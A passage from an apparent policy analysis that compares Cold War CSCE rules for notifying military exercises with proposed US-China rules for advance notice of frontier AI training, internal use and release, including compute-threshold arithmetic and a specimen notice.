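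In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, suggests that this is echoed in China's account of the September 2026 meeting between Trump and Xi, which affirms that "AI must be kept under human control". The American passages that Lonergan compares with it concern a new dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents.

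The two governments issued those commitments in separate announcements. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints them together, and they match almost word for word, except that the American one uses "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese one uses "AI". The Trump administration uses the new term simply as a name for AI, so the difference may be harmless, but it could cause trouble if an official has to decide whether a failure in an ordinary program is an "SI incident".

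The table applies the Madrid tests to the three statements. It omits Geneva because the talks produced no commitment to test. The Madrid test of coverage was based on European geography, which doesn't suit software, so the equivalent test here is whether a commitment covers the activity wherever a party might carry it out, including inside private companies.

| Statement | Militarily significant | Politically binding | Verifiable | Coverage |
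|---|---|---|---|---|
| US declaration, 2023 | Partly. Better testing could prevent accidents, but a rival learns little | Weakly. It sets out what armed forces "should" do | No | Omits China and Russia |
| US-China statement on nuclear use, 2024 | Barely. The subject is grave, but neither side learns anything new | Yes, on the word of two presidents | No | The decision to launch, but not the AI that may inform it |
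| Chinese account of the 2026 summit | Too general to tell | Doubtful, unless Washington adopts the sentence as its own | No | All AI, with no definition of control |

The 2024 statement does best on political commitment, but it leaves a large gap. A president could personally order a launch based on a warning from an AI system without either government breaking its word.

American officials have since used language similar to the Chinese sentence of 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the two sides expected to exchange best practices for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Exchanging practices is more concrete than stating a principle, though it commits neither country to adopting the other's practices. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails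 because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

### Whether to begin with a declaration

Rivals can agree on a declaration before they are ready to accept verification, and the declaration may keep them talking. The newsletter aisafetychina, in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, credits the Geneva meeting with a later agreement, presumably the nuclear statement. If that is right, the talks that Singer counts as a failure achieved something. But the newsletter also describes a two-year freeze in direct US-China engagement on AI safety after May 2024, so the statement did not quickly lead to anything more. The CSCE is a poor precedent for beginning with principles alone, because the Final Act contained both its principles and its first notification measure, which later negotiators built on.

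A government can also trade a declaration for concrete measures. The Soviet Union wanted a declaration at Stockholm, and NATO offered one as part of such a trade. This worked because NATO withheld the declaration until it saw what it would get. The United States and China have already given each other the pledge on nuclear decisions, so neither can trade it now. A government that can still offer a principle its rival wants should ask for a procedure in return.

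Singer would rule out any deal in which the United States eases its chip controls in return for more Chinese promises on safety. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, agrees, arguing that a government that takes up safety as a concession will do it half-heartedly. The argument is sound for research, which needs sustained interest, but weaker for a simple duty to notify, which an unenthusiastic official can perform. Holding AI talks alongside trade talks may still encourage such a deal. China's commerce ministry announced that the first AI dialogue of 2026 took place within the two countries' trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026), where the same officials negotiate tariffs.

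The main argument against declarations is that a government can easily sign one and ignore it. The Soviet Union proposed its treaty on the non-use of force while its army was fighting in Afghanistan. Governments also evade procedures, as Moscow did with Zapad-81. But the notification rule specified a number of troops and a strip of land, so Washington could make a precise complaint that Moscow had to answer with a specific excuse, which the Madrid meeting then removed. If a government breaks a promise to keep AI under human control, the others first have to prove it, and even then the promise contains no figure or boundary for them to tighten.

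Critics also worry that leaders will announce a principle, take the credit and stop there. Stockholm shows that leaders can go further, although the delegates there had agreed on criteria and a closing date. The September 2026 summit had a date for the next exchange of views, but Lonergan points out that its measures had no means of verification or enforcement.

Sheehan recommends a more modest course, in which the two countries pursue safety in parallel, compare how they test models, and treat binding agreements as a bonus. Officials could not rely on each other's promises, but they could judge from a serious conversation whether the other side understands a risk. MacCarthy and Schonander also favour a technical exchange without negotiation. Such talks would meet at most the first of the Madrid tests, and Sheehan accepts that they guarantee nothing. They would probably do more good than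 another general statement, because an engineer who learns a better way to test for a dangerous ability can use it whatever the two governments think of each other.

Drafters could also turn the pledge on nuclear decisions into a procedure. Each government would describe, in general terms, who must authorise a launch and what kinds of AI system supply information to that person. It would also report changes once a year and answer the other's questions. Neither could verify the answers, so this too would fail the third Madrid test. But each could compare the other's specific account with its own intelligence, and a government would find it harder to explain away a false answer than a breach of "human control", which the two sides have never defined.

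## Writing a rule for advance notice of military exercises

Advance notice of military exercises was the first procedure the CSCE states agreed on, and they have tightened it several times since 1975. Such a rule must specify which activities require notice, how early the notice is due, where the rule applies, what the notice must contain and what is exempt. Diplomats call an exercise notifiable if it is large enough to require notice. Most problems with the CSCE's rules arose because governments followed the wording but still told their neighbours less than the drafters had hoped.

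### The rule in 1975, 1986 and 2011

| | Final Act, 1975 | Stockholm Document, 1986 | Vienna Document 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | More than 25,000 troops | At least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks | At least 9,000 troops or 250 tanks, with further figures for other armoured vehicles and artillery |
| Landings and parachute drops | No separate figure | 3,000 troops | 3,000 troops |
| Lead time | 21 days | 42 days | 42 days |
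| Area | Europe, but only a 250 km strip of Soviet territory | Europe as far as the Urals | Europe as far as the Urals, and Central Asia |
| Exemption | Manoeuvres arranged at short notice | Alert exercises | Alert exercises |
| Very large exercises | No limit | Forbidden unless forecast | Also limited in number |

The 21 days were a compromise. According to the U.S. Department of State's *CSCE/CBM'S* (1977), a cable to the NATO capitals, Soviet negotiators answered a proposal for 60 days' notice by suggesting five. Their military advisers suspected that the West wanted the notices so it could get its intelligence-gathering equipment into place. The suspicion was reasonable, since a rival can use a notice to decide where and when to look. The Final Act also let a government that arranged a manoeuvre at shorter notice announce it "at the earliest possible opportunity", and no other state could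 judge whether the government could have announced it earlier.

The Stockholm Document doubled the lead time to six weeks and replaced the earlier, looser exemption with one for alert exercises, which begin without advance notice to the troops involved. The longer lead time also gives states time to arrange observers. For larger exercises, the host sends invitations with the notice, and the other states have 21 days to reply.

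The Final Act's *Document on confidence-building measures and certain aspects of security and disarmament* counted only troops. The Stockholm text, as the U.S. Department of State reproduces it, is much harder to evade. Support troops count towards the total, and an exercise requires notice if it reaches the threshold at any time. Three hundred tanks are enough by themselves to require notice, so an armoured exercise with few infantry is covered. The host country must give notice even if only foreign troops take part, and a visiting army must give its own notice if its contingent reaches the threshold.

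The rule still applies only if the troops belong to a division or to at least two brigades or regiments and exercise under a single operational command. The notice includes air forces only if the planner expects them to fly 200 or more sorties in support of the land exercise.

The threshold of 13,000 troops also allowed the Soviet army to exercise a whole division without telling anyone, since Blackwill and Legro (1989), in *Constraining Ground Force Exercises of NATO and the Warsaw Pact*, put the size of a Warsaw Pact division at 11,500 to 12,500 troops. They recommended a lower threshold, backed by more inspections. They reasoned that one division posed no threat of surprise attack, but that the total amount of training at that level would show what an army was becoming capable of. The later threshold of 9,000 would have covered such a division.

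### What the notice must say

The Stockholm notice asks for much more than the outline that the Final Act required, and it follows a fixed form with four parts:

- **General information:** the name and general purpose of the exercise, the states involved, the level of command in charge, and the start and end dates.
- **Forces:** the number of troops, in total and for each state; the number and type of divisions; tanks, and anti-tank missile launchers mounted on armoured vehicles; artillery and rocket launchers of 100 mm calibre or more; helicopters by category; and the number of aircraft sorties, with their purpose and the categories of aircraft. The notice also covers any naval gunfire or other support from ships. Landings, parachute drops and transfers of troops have shorter lists of their own.
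- **Area and timing:** the boundaries of the exercise, and the dates, place and tactical purpose of each phase, from the transfer of troops through their concentration and the active exercise to recovery.
- **Other information:** any changes since the annual calendar, and any connection with other notifiable activities.

The third part is probably the most useful to a worried neighbour, who can infer little about intentions from a total of 20,000 troops. With a schedule of phases, the neighbour knows when those troops should have left the area. If they are still there a week later, it can ask why. The question about connected activities matters because a government could otherwise present one large operation as several small ones.

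A fixed form also leaves less room for grudging compliance. On Sunday, 4 January 1976, the Soviet defence ministry called in foreign military attachés to announce the Kavkaz exercise, exactly 21 days before it began. U.S. State Department analysts found that the notice contained everything the Final Act prescribed, but considerably less than Western governments had been sending. The notice gave the strength as "about 25,000 troops".

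### The calendar and the limits on large exercises

By 15 November each year, every state must send the others a calendar of its notifiable exercises for the following year. The entries are shorter than the later notices and give a 14-day period in which the exercise will start. Czechoslovakia's entry for the exercise Ohre 89, for example, gave totals of 13,200 troops and 220 tanks, named the towns marking out the area, and listed one infantry division and part of a tank division. If plans change, the state must report the change no later than in its notice of the exercise.

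The Stockholm Document's constraining provisions depend on the same November deadline. A state may not hold an exercise with more than 40,000 troops unless that year's calendar includes it. For an exercise with more than 75,000 troops, the state must also have sent a forecast one November earlier. The state must also forecast exercises between the two figures if it is already planning them, but it may still hold one it did not forecast if the calendar includes it.

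These provisions came out of a dispute about banning large exercises. Blackwill and Legro trace a Soviet proposal for a ban above 40,000 to 50,000 troops to 1979. The ban would have hurt NATO more than the Warsaw Pact, because NATO depended on reinforcements from across the Atlantic and needed large exercises to practise receiving them. In June 1986 the Soviet Union offered to permit one exercise above 40,000 troops every third year, but NATO was still not interested. Under the Stockholm compromise, an army could hold exercises of any size if it planned them far enough ahead. The Vienna Document 2011, however, allows each state only one exercise above 40,000 troops in three years, which is very close to the 1986 Soviet offer.

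In a crisis, ministers may hesitate to mobilise on ambiguous intelligence, because mobilising is disruptive and could itself provoke a war. Blackwill and Legro argue that a fixed limit on the size of exercises would give ministers a clear standard for judging the other side's intentions. They were discussing a later proposal for a flat cap of 40,000 troops, but the argument applies equally to the Stockholm rule, under which an exercise of 60,000 troops that appears in no calendar is itself a warning.

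### Four exercises, worked through

Suppose a planner wants to start an exercise on 1 September 1989 in the area the Stockholm Document covers. The notice is due 42 days earlier, on 21 July.

| Troops | By 15 November 1987 | By 15 November 1988 | By 21 July 1989 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12,500 | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| 14,000 | Nothing | List it in the calendar | Send the notice |
| 41,000 | Send a forecast, if already planning it | List it, or the exercise may not take place | Send the notice and invite observers |
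| 76,000 | Send a forecast, or the exercise may not take place | List it, or the exercise may not take place | Send the notice and invite observers |

The smallest exercise, with 12,500 troops, would still require notice if it included 300 tanks, or a landing or parachute drop by 3,000 troops. It would also become notifiable if another 500 soldiers joined halfway through, when it would be too late to give 42 days' notice. A careful planner might well send a notice even if the planned exercise didn't require one.

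If the planner doesn't think of the exercise until March 1989, the 14,000-troop version can still go ahead. The state informs the others as soon as possible, and under the document, such additions need only be "as few as possible". The planner must cut the 41,000-troop version to 40,000 or wait until 1990. The 76,000-troop version has missed both deadlines. The next forecast, in November 1989, covers 1991, so the planner must wait until 1991 or cut the exercise to 75,000 troops and hold it in 1990.

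Because the deadlines are tied to the calendar year, the actual warning time varies a great deal and can be much shorter than the one and two years people often cite for the two limits. A 76,000-troop exercise starting on 2 January 1989 needed a forecast only thirteen and a half months earlier, while one starting at the end of that December needed a forecast more than two years earlier. For an exercise of 41,000 troops on 2 January, the calendar deadline falls just 48 days before the start, hardly more than the ordinary notice. Drafters who want a year's warning should set the deadline a year before the activity starts.

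A dispute in 1988 exposed another gap. It concerned Certain Challenge, an American exercise in West Germany described by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 1989). In December 1986 the United States forecast 60,000 to 75,000 troops. The calendar for 1988 gave 97,000, and in the end 128,500 took part. The Soviet Union and Czechoslovakia complained that West Germany, as host, had sent no two-year forecast. SIPRI agreed with the West Germans, because a state has to forecast only if its own forces exceed 40,000, and the United States had sent a forecast.

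That answers the complaint as the two governments made it, but the forecast troop number is more troubling. The document forbids exercises above 75,000 troops unless a forecast has mentioned them, but it doesn't limit how far the actual exercise may exceed the forecast. A government could comply by giving a low estimate and raising it later. A limit of, say, 20 per cent above the forecast would have prevented this.

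### How many notices states sent

The table combines a defence minister's answer to the British parliament in Hansard (1978), Blackwill and Legro's count for the whole Helsinki period, and the calendars in SIPRI (1988) and the 1989 yearbook.

| Period | What the figures count | NATO | Warsaw Pact | Neutral and non-aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 1975 to March 1978 | Announced exercises above 25,000 troops | 7 | 6 | 1 |
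| 1975 to 1986 | All announced exercises | 69 | 28 | Not given |
| 1987 | Exercises in the calendar | 17 | 25 | 5 |
| 1988 | Exercises in the calendar | 13 | 22 | 3 |
| 1989 | Exercises in the calendar | 11 | 17 | 3 |

(The 1989 yearbook gives NATO 14 exercises for 1988, but its own total of 38 leaves room for only 13, which is also the number in the earlier list.)

Up to 1986, NATO announced 69 exercises and the Warsaw Pact announced 28. Most of the difference came from voluntary notices of exercises with fewer than 25,000 troops, of which NATO gave 36 and the Warsaw Pact gave 4. For larger exercises, the totals were 33 and 24. The U.S. Department of State's analysts concluded that Moscow had never intended to announce smaller manoeuvres, and may have thought NATO was announcing them to try to create a precedent.

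When the threshold fell from 25,000 troops to 13,000, the Warsaw Pact began announcing more exercises than NATO. Blackwill and Legro's totals for 1987 and 1988 are lower than SIPRI's but also show the Pact ahead. They suggest that the Pact may have been holding many exercises below 25,000 troops all along without announcing them. Alternatively, Moscow may have inflated the numbers to advertise its new openness. American officials claimed some evidence that the Pact was grouping unrelated activities to make them large enough to announce. If the first explanation is right, much of the Soviet army's activity had gone unannounced under the old threshold.

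States almost always met the deadlines. SIPRI counted 86 notices by December 1988 and found only two late, both from neutral or non-aligned countries. Austria announced an exercise three days before it began, and Yugoslavia gave a few weeks' notice of another.

The limits on very large exercises applied almost entirely to NATO. Seven of the eight exercises in the first two-year forecast were NATO's, as were all nine in the next two forecasts. The Soviet Union forecast one exercise above 40,000 troops in this period, but held it with 21,000.

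### Staying below the threshold

Any numerical threshold gives planners a reason to keep exercises just below it. In 1975 Western newspapers accused the Warsaw Pact of trimming exercises to stay below the threshold of 25,000 troops, but the U.S. Department of State's analysts found no evidence of this. They thought Kavkaz and a second Soviet exercise in 1976 may have been well below that threshold, and that Moscow may have announced them anyway to improve its record.

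In 1988 a Czechoslovak major general, Frank, made the accusation against NATO. In *Zkušenosti z výsledků účasti československých pozorovatelů na cvičeních NATO*, an article on what Czechoslovak observers had learned at NATO exercises, he wrote that NATO had cut its notifiable exercises from 30 in 1986 to 17 in 1987. He claimed that West Germany had reduced divisional exercises to between 10,000 and 12,000 troops, that Italy had stopped holding field exercises above brigade level, and that several armies had merged exercises to announce fewer of them.

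Frank wrote in a Warsaw Pact army's journal and praised his own side's conduct without reservation, but SIPRI confirms some of his details. It also counts 17 NATO exercises for 1987, and it reports that neutral Switzerland cut all three of its planned exercises to below 13,000 troops. The West German figures are harder to check, because the calendars list only exercises above the threshold. His evidence for the motive is weaker still. By his own account, Italy had just reorganised its army to do without divisions, which is enough to explain why it stopped exercising them. Merging exercises also produces a larger one, which is easier to see and more likely to require observers.

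The Soviet Union gave grounds for the same suspicion a year later, when it announced that it would cut some of its autumn exercises in Eastern Europe to 13,000 troops or fewer. It said the reason was its force reductions, which may be true.

The 1988 calendar also shows that the threshold influenced what states reported. Eight of its 38 exercises were to have exactly 13,000 troops: six by the Warsaw Pact, and the others by France and Finland. So many identical figures can't reflect real head counts. Some planners probably rounded up to be safe, and others may have wanted credit for openness. Either way, readers of such a notice can infer little more from the number than that the exercise was near the threshold.

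A threshold also does not account for the combined size of exercises held close together. In September 1988 NATO held five exercises in West Germany, with about 240,000 troops in all. The Stockholm Document applied its limits to each one separately and did not restrict the total.

### Movements and alerts

Reforger ("Return of Forces to Germany") was an exercise in which the United States flew one or two divisions to Europe, usually every autumn. The Final Act's notification measure covered "manoeuvres", but each state could decide whether to give notice of troop "movements". Political advisers at the State and Defense Departments believed that the United States would not have to announce Reforger if they called it a movement, according to State Department cables from the years after Helsinki. The cables are described on Unredacted, the blog of the National Security Archive, an American group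 that publishes declassified documents.

The Stockholm Document closed this gap by requiring notice of troop transfers into the area, at the usual thresholds, if the troops were coming for a notifiable exercise or were to be concentrated in one place. But the rule applies only to formed units. Twice a year the Soviet Union flew about 125,000 conscripts to Eastern Europe to replace others who were going home, three times as many troops as in NATO's largest reinforcement exercises. Blackwill and Legro explain that these rotations needed no notice because the recruits travelled as individuals and dispersed when they arrived. The rotations still worried NATO, since it was sometimes hard to tell quickly whether the outgoing troops had left.

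The exemption for alert exercises is a much larger gap. An army has to test whether its units can turn out without warning, and six weeks' public notice would defeat the purpose. The Stockholm Document therefore requires notice only when the troops begin the exercise, and observers only if it lasts more than 72 hours. NATO countries used the exemption in the first year. SIPRI's 1988 yearbook lists an Italian alert with 24,200 troops, an American one with 21,400, and a NATO exercise in West Germany, Active Edge, with about 200,000 troops from six countries. Frank conceded that the alerts he described complied with the document.

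Active Edge was far larger than anything in that year's calendar for 1988, and no state outside NATO was entitled to advance notice of it. It also involved well over 75,000 troops. The document forbids exercises of that size without a forecast, but only if they are "subject to prior notification", and it does not specify whether alerts are. NATO's practice implies that they are not. On that reading, a government can avoid both the notice and the limits on size by not telling its own soldiers in advance. Russia later made heavy use of the same exemption. A safer rule would have capped the size and length of exempt alerts, or limited how many a state may hold each year.

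### Able Archer 83

Able Archer 83 was a NATO command-post exercise in November 1983, in which headquarters staff rehearsed the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. It followed that autumn's Reforger exercise, for which the United States had flown 19,000 soldiers to Europe under radio silence. Unredacted quotes a source calling the Soviet military's reaction "unprecedented" and says the military feared a surprise attack.

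The blog suggests that calling Reforger a movement contributed to the danger. It says the United States probably did not notify the Soviet Union of the 1983 exercises, and argues that a notice would have made a misunderstanding less likely. The cables it describes show that officials after Helsinki looked for a way to avoid giving notice, but they don't show what Washington did in 1983, and the cables from that year were still secret when the blog was written. Blackwill and Legro count Certain Sentinel, the field manoeuvre that belonged to Reforger in January 1986, among NATO's notified exercises. The United States was therefore announcing at least some of the manoeuvres that followed the airlift, even if it called the airlift itself a movement.

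Moscow would in any case have learned little about Able Archer from a notice of Reforger. Command-post exercises simulate most of the forces they direct, so they need few troops in the field. They would normally fall below both the 25,000-troop threshold set in 1975 and the 13,000-troop threshold set in Stockholm in 1986, and the Stockholm rule applies only to activities "in the field". Bulgaria did list a command-post exercise in the calendars for 1988 and 1989, but with 13,000 troops each time.

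Lowering the threshold would not have solved this problem, because Soviet observers were alarmed by what Able Archer rehearsed. A notice on the Stockholm form could describe such an exercise accurately, including the number of helicopters, without mentioning nuclear weapons. According to the blog, a draft NATO press release from the 1970s similarly described Able Archer only as a command-post exercise. A useful rule would have had to name the activity that required notice, such as any rehearsal of nuclear release by an alliance headquarters, and require the notice to disclose it. The superpowers accepted this kind of trigger in 1988, when they agreed to notify each other of launches of intercontinental and submarine-launched ballistic missiles, regardless of how few people were involved.

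## Writing a rule for advance notice of AI training and deployment

A missile launch and an exercise with 13,000 troops are easy to recognise, so a government knows when it must notify its rivals. AI has no equally clear trigger. Drafters could tie notice to the computing power used in training, what the finished model can do, its release, its use inside the company that built it, or its use in weapons. Several governments already require or invite developers to report some of this to them, and an international rule could borrow from these domestic schemes.

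### Notice duties at home

| Rule | Trigger | When developers report | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, 2024 | Training compute above 10²⁵ operations | Within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of knowing that they will | In force |
| US executive order, 2023 | Training compute above 10²⁶ operations | On a continuing basis, including plans | Revoked in January 2025 |
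| California's SB 53, 2025 | Training compute above 10²⁶ operations | When they release a model, with regular summaries of risks from internal use | In force |
| US executive order, June 2026 | Cyber abilities, on a classified test | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | Voluntary |
| China's filing system | Offering a generative AI service | Before the service opens | In force |

The EU's rule comes closest to Stockholm's. Article 52 of the AI Act, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 52 AI Act Procedure*, requires a company to notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the compute condition, or of when "it becomes known that it will be met". A company that plans a run of 3 × 10²⁵ operations already knows it will meet the condition, so the duty can arise before training begins. If the company doesn't give notice, the Commission can classify the model on its own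 initiative, a power nobody had over a CSCE state. But the Act excludes models in research or development that have not yet reached the market, according to *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. A company that never sells a model in Europe may therefore not have to give notice of it.

The US federal government has moved away from compulsory notice. President Biden's 2023 order required companies to report both planned and ongoing training, but President Trump revoked it on the first day of his new term, according to the legal news site Mondaq. Under Trump's own order of June 2026, developers may choose to give the government early access to "covered frontier models", and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify (Morrison Foerster, *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote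 Collaboration with AI Developers*). In practice, developers have had less choice than the order suggests. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by the American advocacy group ARI, reports that in the same month the administration effectively restricted the deployment of Anthropic's most capable models and asked OpenAI to hold one back.

China regulates AI services more than training runs. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes how the Cyberspace Administration requires security assessments from developers of large language models and clears generative AI services through its filing system.

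None of these rules provides for notifying a foreign government. But the US and Chinese governments both often learn of an important model shortly before the public does, so exchanging notices at that point would require little new domestic reporting.

### Training compute

The party giving notice knows roughly how much compute a training run will use before it starts, just as a state knows roughly how many troops will join an exercise. A rival that has estimated a data centre's capacity can also work out the most compute its owner could use for training there in a month.

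The rules for counting compute need as much care as Stockholm's counting rules. Developers often make a small model by distillation, training it on a large model's answers. The EU counts the large model's compute towards the small one's total, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), from the law blog Technology's Legal Edge. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) warns that if regulators count only the final training run and ignore discarded attempts, developers can leave out much of the work.

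A more serious problem is that the same number of operations produces a better model every year. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. A rule set at 10²⁶ would have required no notice of those models. In *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called this very bad news for international agreements that depend on monitoring compute. A commenter pointed out that Anthropic said "most" models, so its strongest may well have used more.

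Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast a compute line slips. They combined the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into one scale of capability, then calculated how much compute developers needed to reach a given point on it. Their central estimate is that the amount falls about sixfold a year. Over two years that makes a factor of 36:

10²⁶ ÷ 6² ≈ 2.8 × 10²⁴ operations

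A developer could thus match, in December 2028 and with under 3 per cent of the compute, a model that only just reached the threshold in December 2026. Nobody would have to give notice of the later model, even under the EU's lower threshold, because after about fifteen months a model of that ability could be trained with less compute than the EU threshold. To keep catching models of the same ability, drafters would have to divide the threshold by six every year. The CSCE states lowered theirs from 25,000 troops in 1975 to 9,000 in the Vienna Document 2011, a factor of 2.8. A compute threshold would have to fall by the same factor in about seven months.

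The estimate is very uncertain because it rests on three families of Meta's Llama models, whose separate results range from no gain to a fiftyfold gain a year. After two years, the line could still be accurate or be 2,500 times too high. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, adds that many improvements help mainly in large training runs, so a developer with little compute may gain less than the average suggests. A drafter should plan for a yearly review and not rely on the figure of six.

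Drafters can't set the threshold very low either, because the few notices that mattered would be lost among reports of routine experiments. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. A run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 29 days, but a run of 10²⁵ would take less than three, so the developer could complete more than a hundred of the smaller runs in a year.

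Anthropic's June policy framework (2026) avoids this by applying a threshold to developers. The proposed rules cover a company that develops models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently. An agreement between governments would have to apply the spending test to state laboratories too, and their budgets may be secret.

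### Measured capability

A rule that requires notice when a model reaches a capability threshold can give warning of the model's use, but little warning of its training. The developer cannot measure a model's capabilities until there is a model to test, and outsiders cannot test one that the developer keeps in-house. The threshold does track what rivals worry about, which is what a model can do, and outsiders can test a model once it is released. The research group Epoch AI publishes an index that combines many such tests. Its *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the index grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before.

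The American threshold is also a poor model for diplomacy, because two governments can't agree to notify each other about AI systems above a threshold that one of them won't disclose. WSGR Data Advisor (2026) explains that the June order calls for a classified benchmarking process because publishing the test could reveal what the government knows about cyber operations.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed using pretraining loss, which developers can measure earlier. It shows how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, before reinforcement learning teaches it to solve problems and follow instructions. Developers can use it to forecast how strong the model will be after reinforcement learning. Pachocki suggested that laboratories adopt "common limits" based partly on loss, and cross each one only when they can monitor their models well enough.

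Kaplan replied that loss doesn't measure what the second stage adds. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that three versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. It also reports that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than o3 but a lower score, 137 against 149. The companies measure loss on different texts, so a shared limit would first need a shared test. A limit on loss alone might also push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could bring its own safety risks.

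### Release, internal use and weapons

Public release is the easiest event to count, because a rival's officials can see it happen. Advance notice would still be useful, especially for models that anyone can download, since the developer can't take them back. MacCarthy and Schonander note that anyone can download almost all Chinese models.

However, a rule triggered by release would miss the strongest models. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Anthropic's charts include three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026, and that the last scores well above the company's best public model. A rule that did not cover unreleased models would leave as large a gap as Stockholm's exemption for alert exercises.

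In principle, internal use is the better trigger for notice. A model can start to write code and run experiments for its developer months before any customer sees it, and that is when rivals begin to worry about a sudden lead. But outsiders can measure almost none of this use. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offers three figures: the share of research that AI performs, how well staff oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. All three come from the company's own records, though it plans to admit outside evaluators. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies log every computing job by type and publish the totals. They concede that the basic version isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, but think extra auditing could reduce the error to about 6 per cent.

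The drafters would also have to define internal use. A company could describe months of ordinary work as "testing", much as American officials hoped to call Reforger a movement. A workable definition might be that internal use begins on the first day the model does routine work for the developer outside a test.

The CSCE's methods best suit a rule that requires notice when AI is fielded in weapons. Foreign officers can count drones, and the defence ministry that must give notice also owns the equipment, so no company has to co-operate. But a software update can make an ordinary drone autonomous without any visible change, and the rule wouldn't cover a general-purpose model that helps a cyber unit find software flaws, because the model isn't in a weapon. Miotto's proposed exchange of military AI plans could cover weapons that use AI, separately from any notice about frontier models.

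The most promising rule for frontier models would use compute and spending to decide which developers must report, since both are known early. Those developers would then have to give notice before they start internal use of any model more capable than the last one they reported, and again before they release it.

### A specimen notice

The notice below is for an imaginary training run by a company in State A. It follows Stockholm's four headings, and the last column lists the refusals a drafter should expect.

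| Heading | Specimen entry | Who would refuse, and why |
|---|---|---|
| General information | "Cedar", a general-purpose model to succeed the developer's best public one | Probably nobody |
| | Developer's name and the officer responsible | Probably nobody |
| | Military customers: none | The government, if the true answer is classified |
| Forces | Compute: between 3 × 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations, including reinforcement learning | The company would accept a range but not a figure, which would show competitors how efficiently it trains |
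| | Number and type of chips | The company, because they indicate its costs |
| | Size and design of the model, training data and methods | The company, because they could help a competitor build the same model |
| | Expected ability: above the developer's best public model on a public index | The government, for anything about cyber attack |
| Area and timing | Two data centres in State A | Both would refuse exact locations, for fear of theft or sabotage |
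| | Training from March 2027, internal use from June, release no earlier than August | The company would resist the June date, which gives away its product plans |
| Other information | Changes since the annual forecast: start moved from May to March | Probably nobody |
| | Connected runs: learns partly from an earlier, unreleased model | The company, if the earlier model is secret |

The expected refusals have some basis in practice. Anthropic invited the evaluation group METR to study how far AI was speeding up its research, then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company wanted to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". A rival government can expect to be told less than an evaluator the company invited. Anthropic's framework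 also lists architecture, cost and size among the details that evaluators should keep confidential. It would have developers mark redactions in public documents and describe what kind of information is missing. A notice should do the same, because a blank with a reason is more reassuring than a vague entry.

Even with these refusals, a rival would learn who is training a large model, roughly how large it is, and when it is due to enter use. The schedule matters most because, if August passes and no model appears, the other government can ask whether the developer found a danger, changed its plans or gave the model to the armed forces. A drafter who has to give up fields in the negotiation should keep the date of internal use and drop the information about chips.

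### Companies as the bound parties

The CSCE's rules bound governments that commanded the troops in question. No government commands Anthropic or DeepSeek in that way, so a state could promise notice and then lack the information to give it. The Stockholm agreement is a partial precedent, since it required a host country to give notice of military activities even when only foreign troops took part. A government can similarly give notice of AI companies' activities without directing them, provided it has the power to find out about them.

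The EU and China have such a power, at least for models that reach their markets. The US federal government relies mainly on agreements with developers. PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests* reports that five developers have signed agreements with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's testing body, and that the center has completed more than 40 evaluations before deployment, some on models still unreleased. Washington may therefore know enough to fill in most of the form, but a company could stop co-operating during a dispute. According to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the June order also requires confidentiality and protection of intellectual property for the models companies submit, so officials who passed the details to Beijing would break the terms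 on which they obtained them.

A federal law would solve both problems if it required the information and specified which fields the government may send abroad. A modest version has a reasonable chance of passing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* describes OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint, which would put the substance of three state laws, including SB 53, into federal law. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the state bills that became law were modest and mirrored existing industry practice, while the most demanding bills failed. A notice requirement limited to what companies already disclose to someone therefore has the best chance.

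Each government would also need an office to send the notice. The Asia Society analysis argues that in both countries the people who can evaluate models are not the ones with authority. This is a serious obstacle to joint testing but a smaller one for notices, because the sender needs only a contact on the other side and the right to demand a completed form. If a company trains its model in a third country, its home government should send the notice, since the host government may know only how many chips the company has rented.

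### Racing and changing plans

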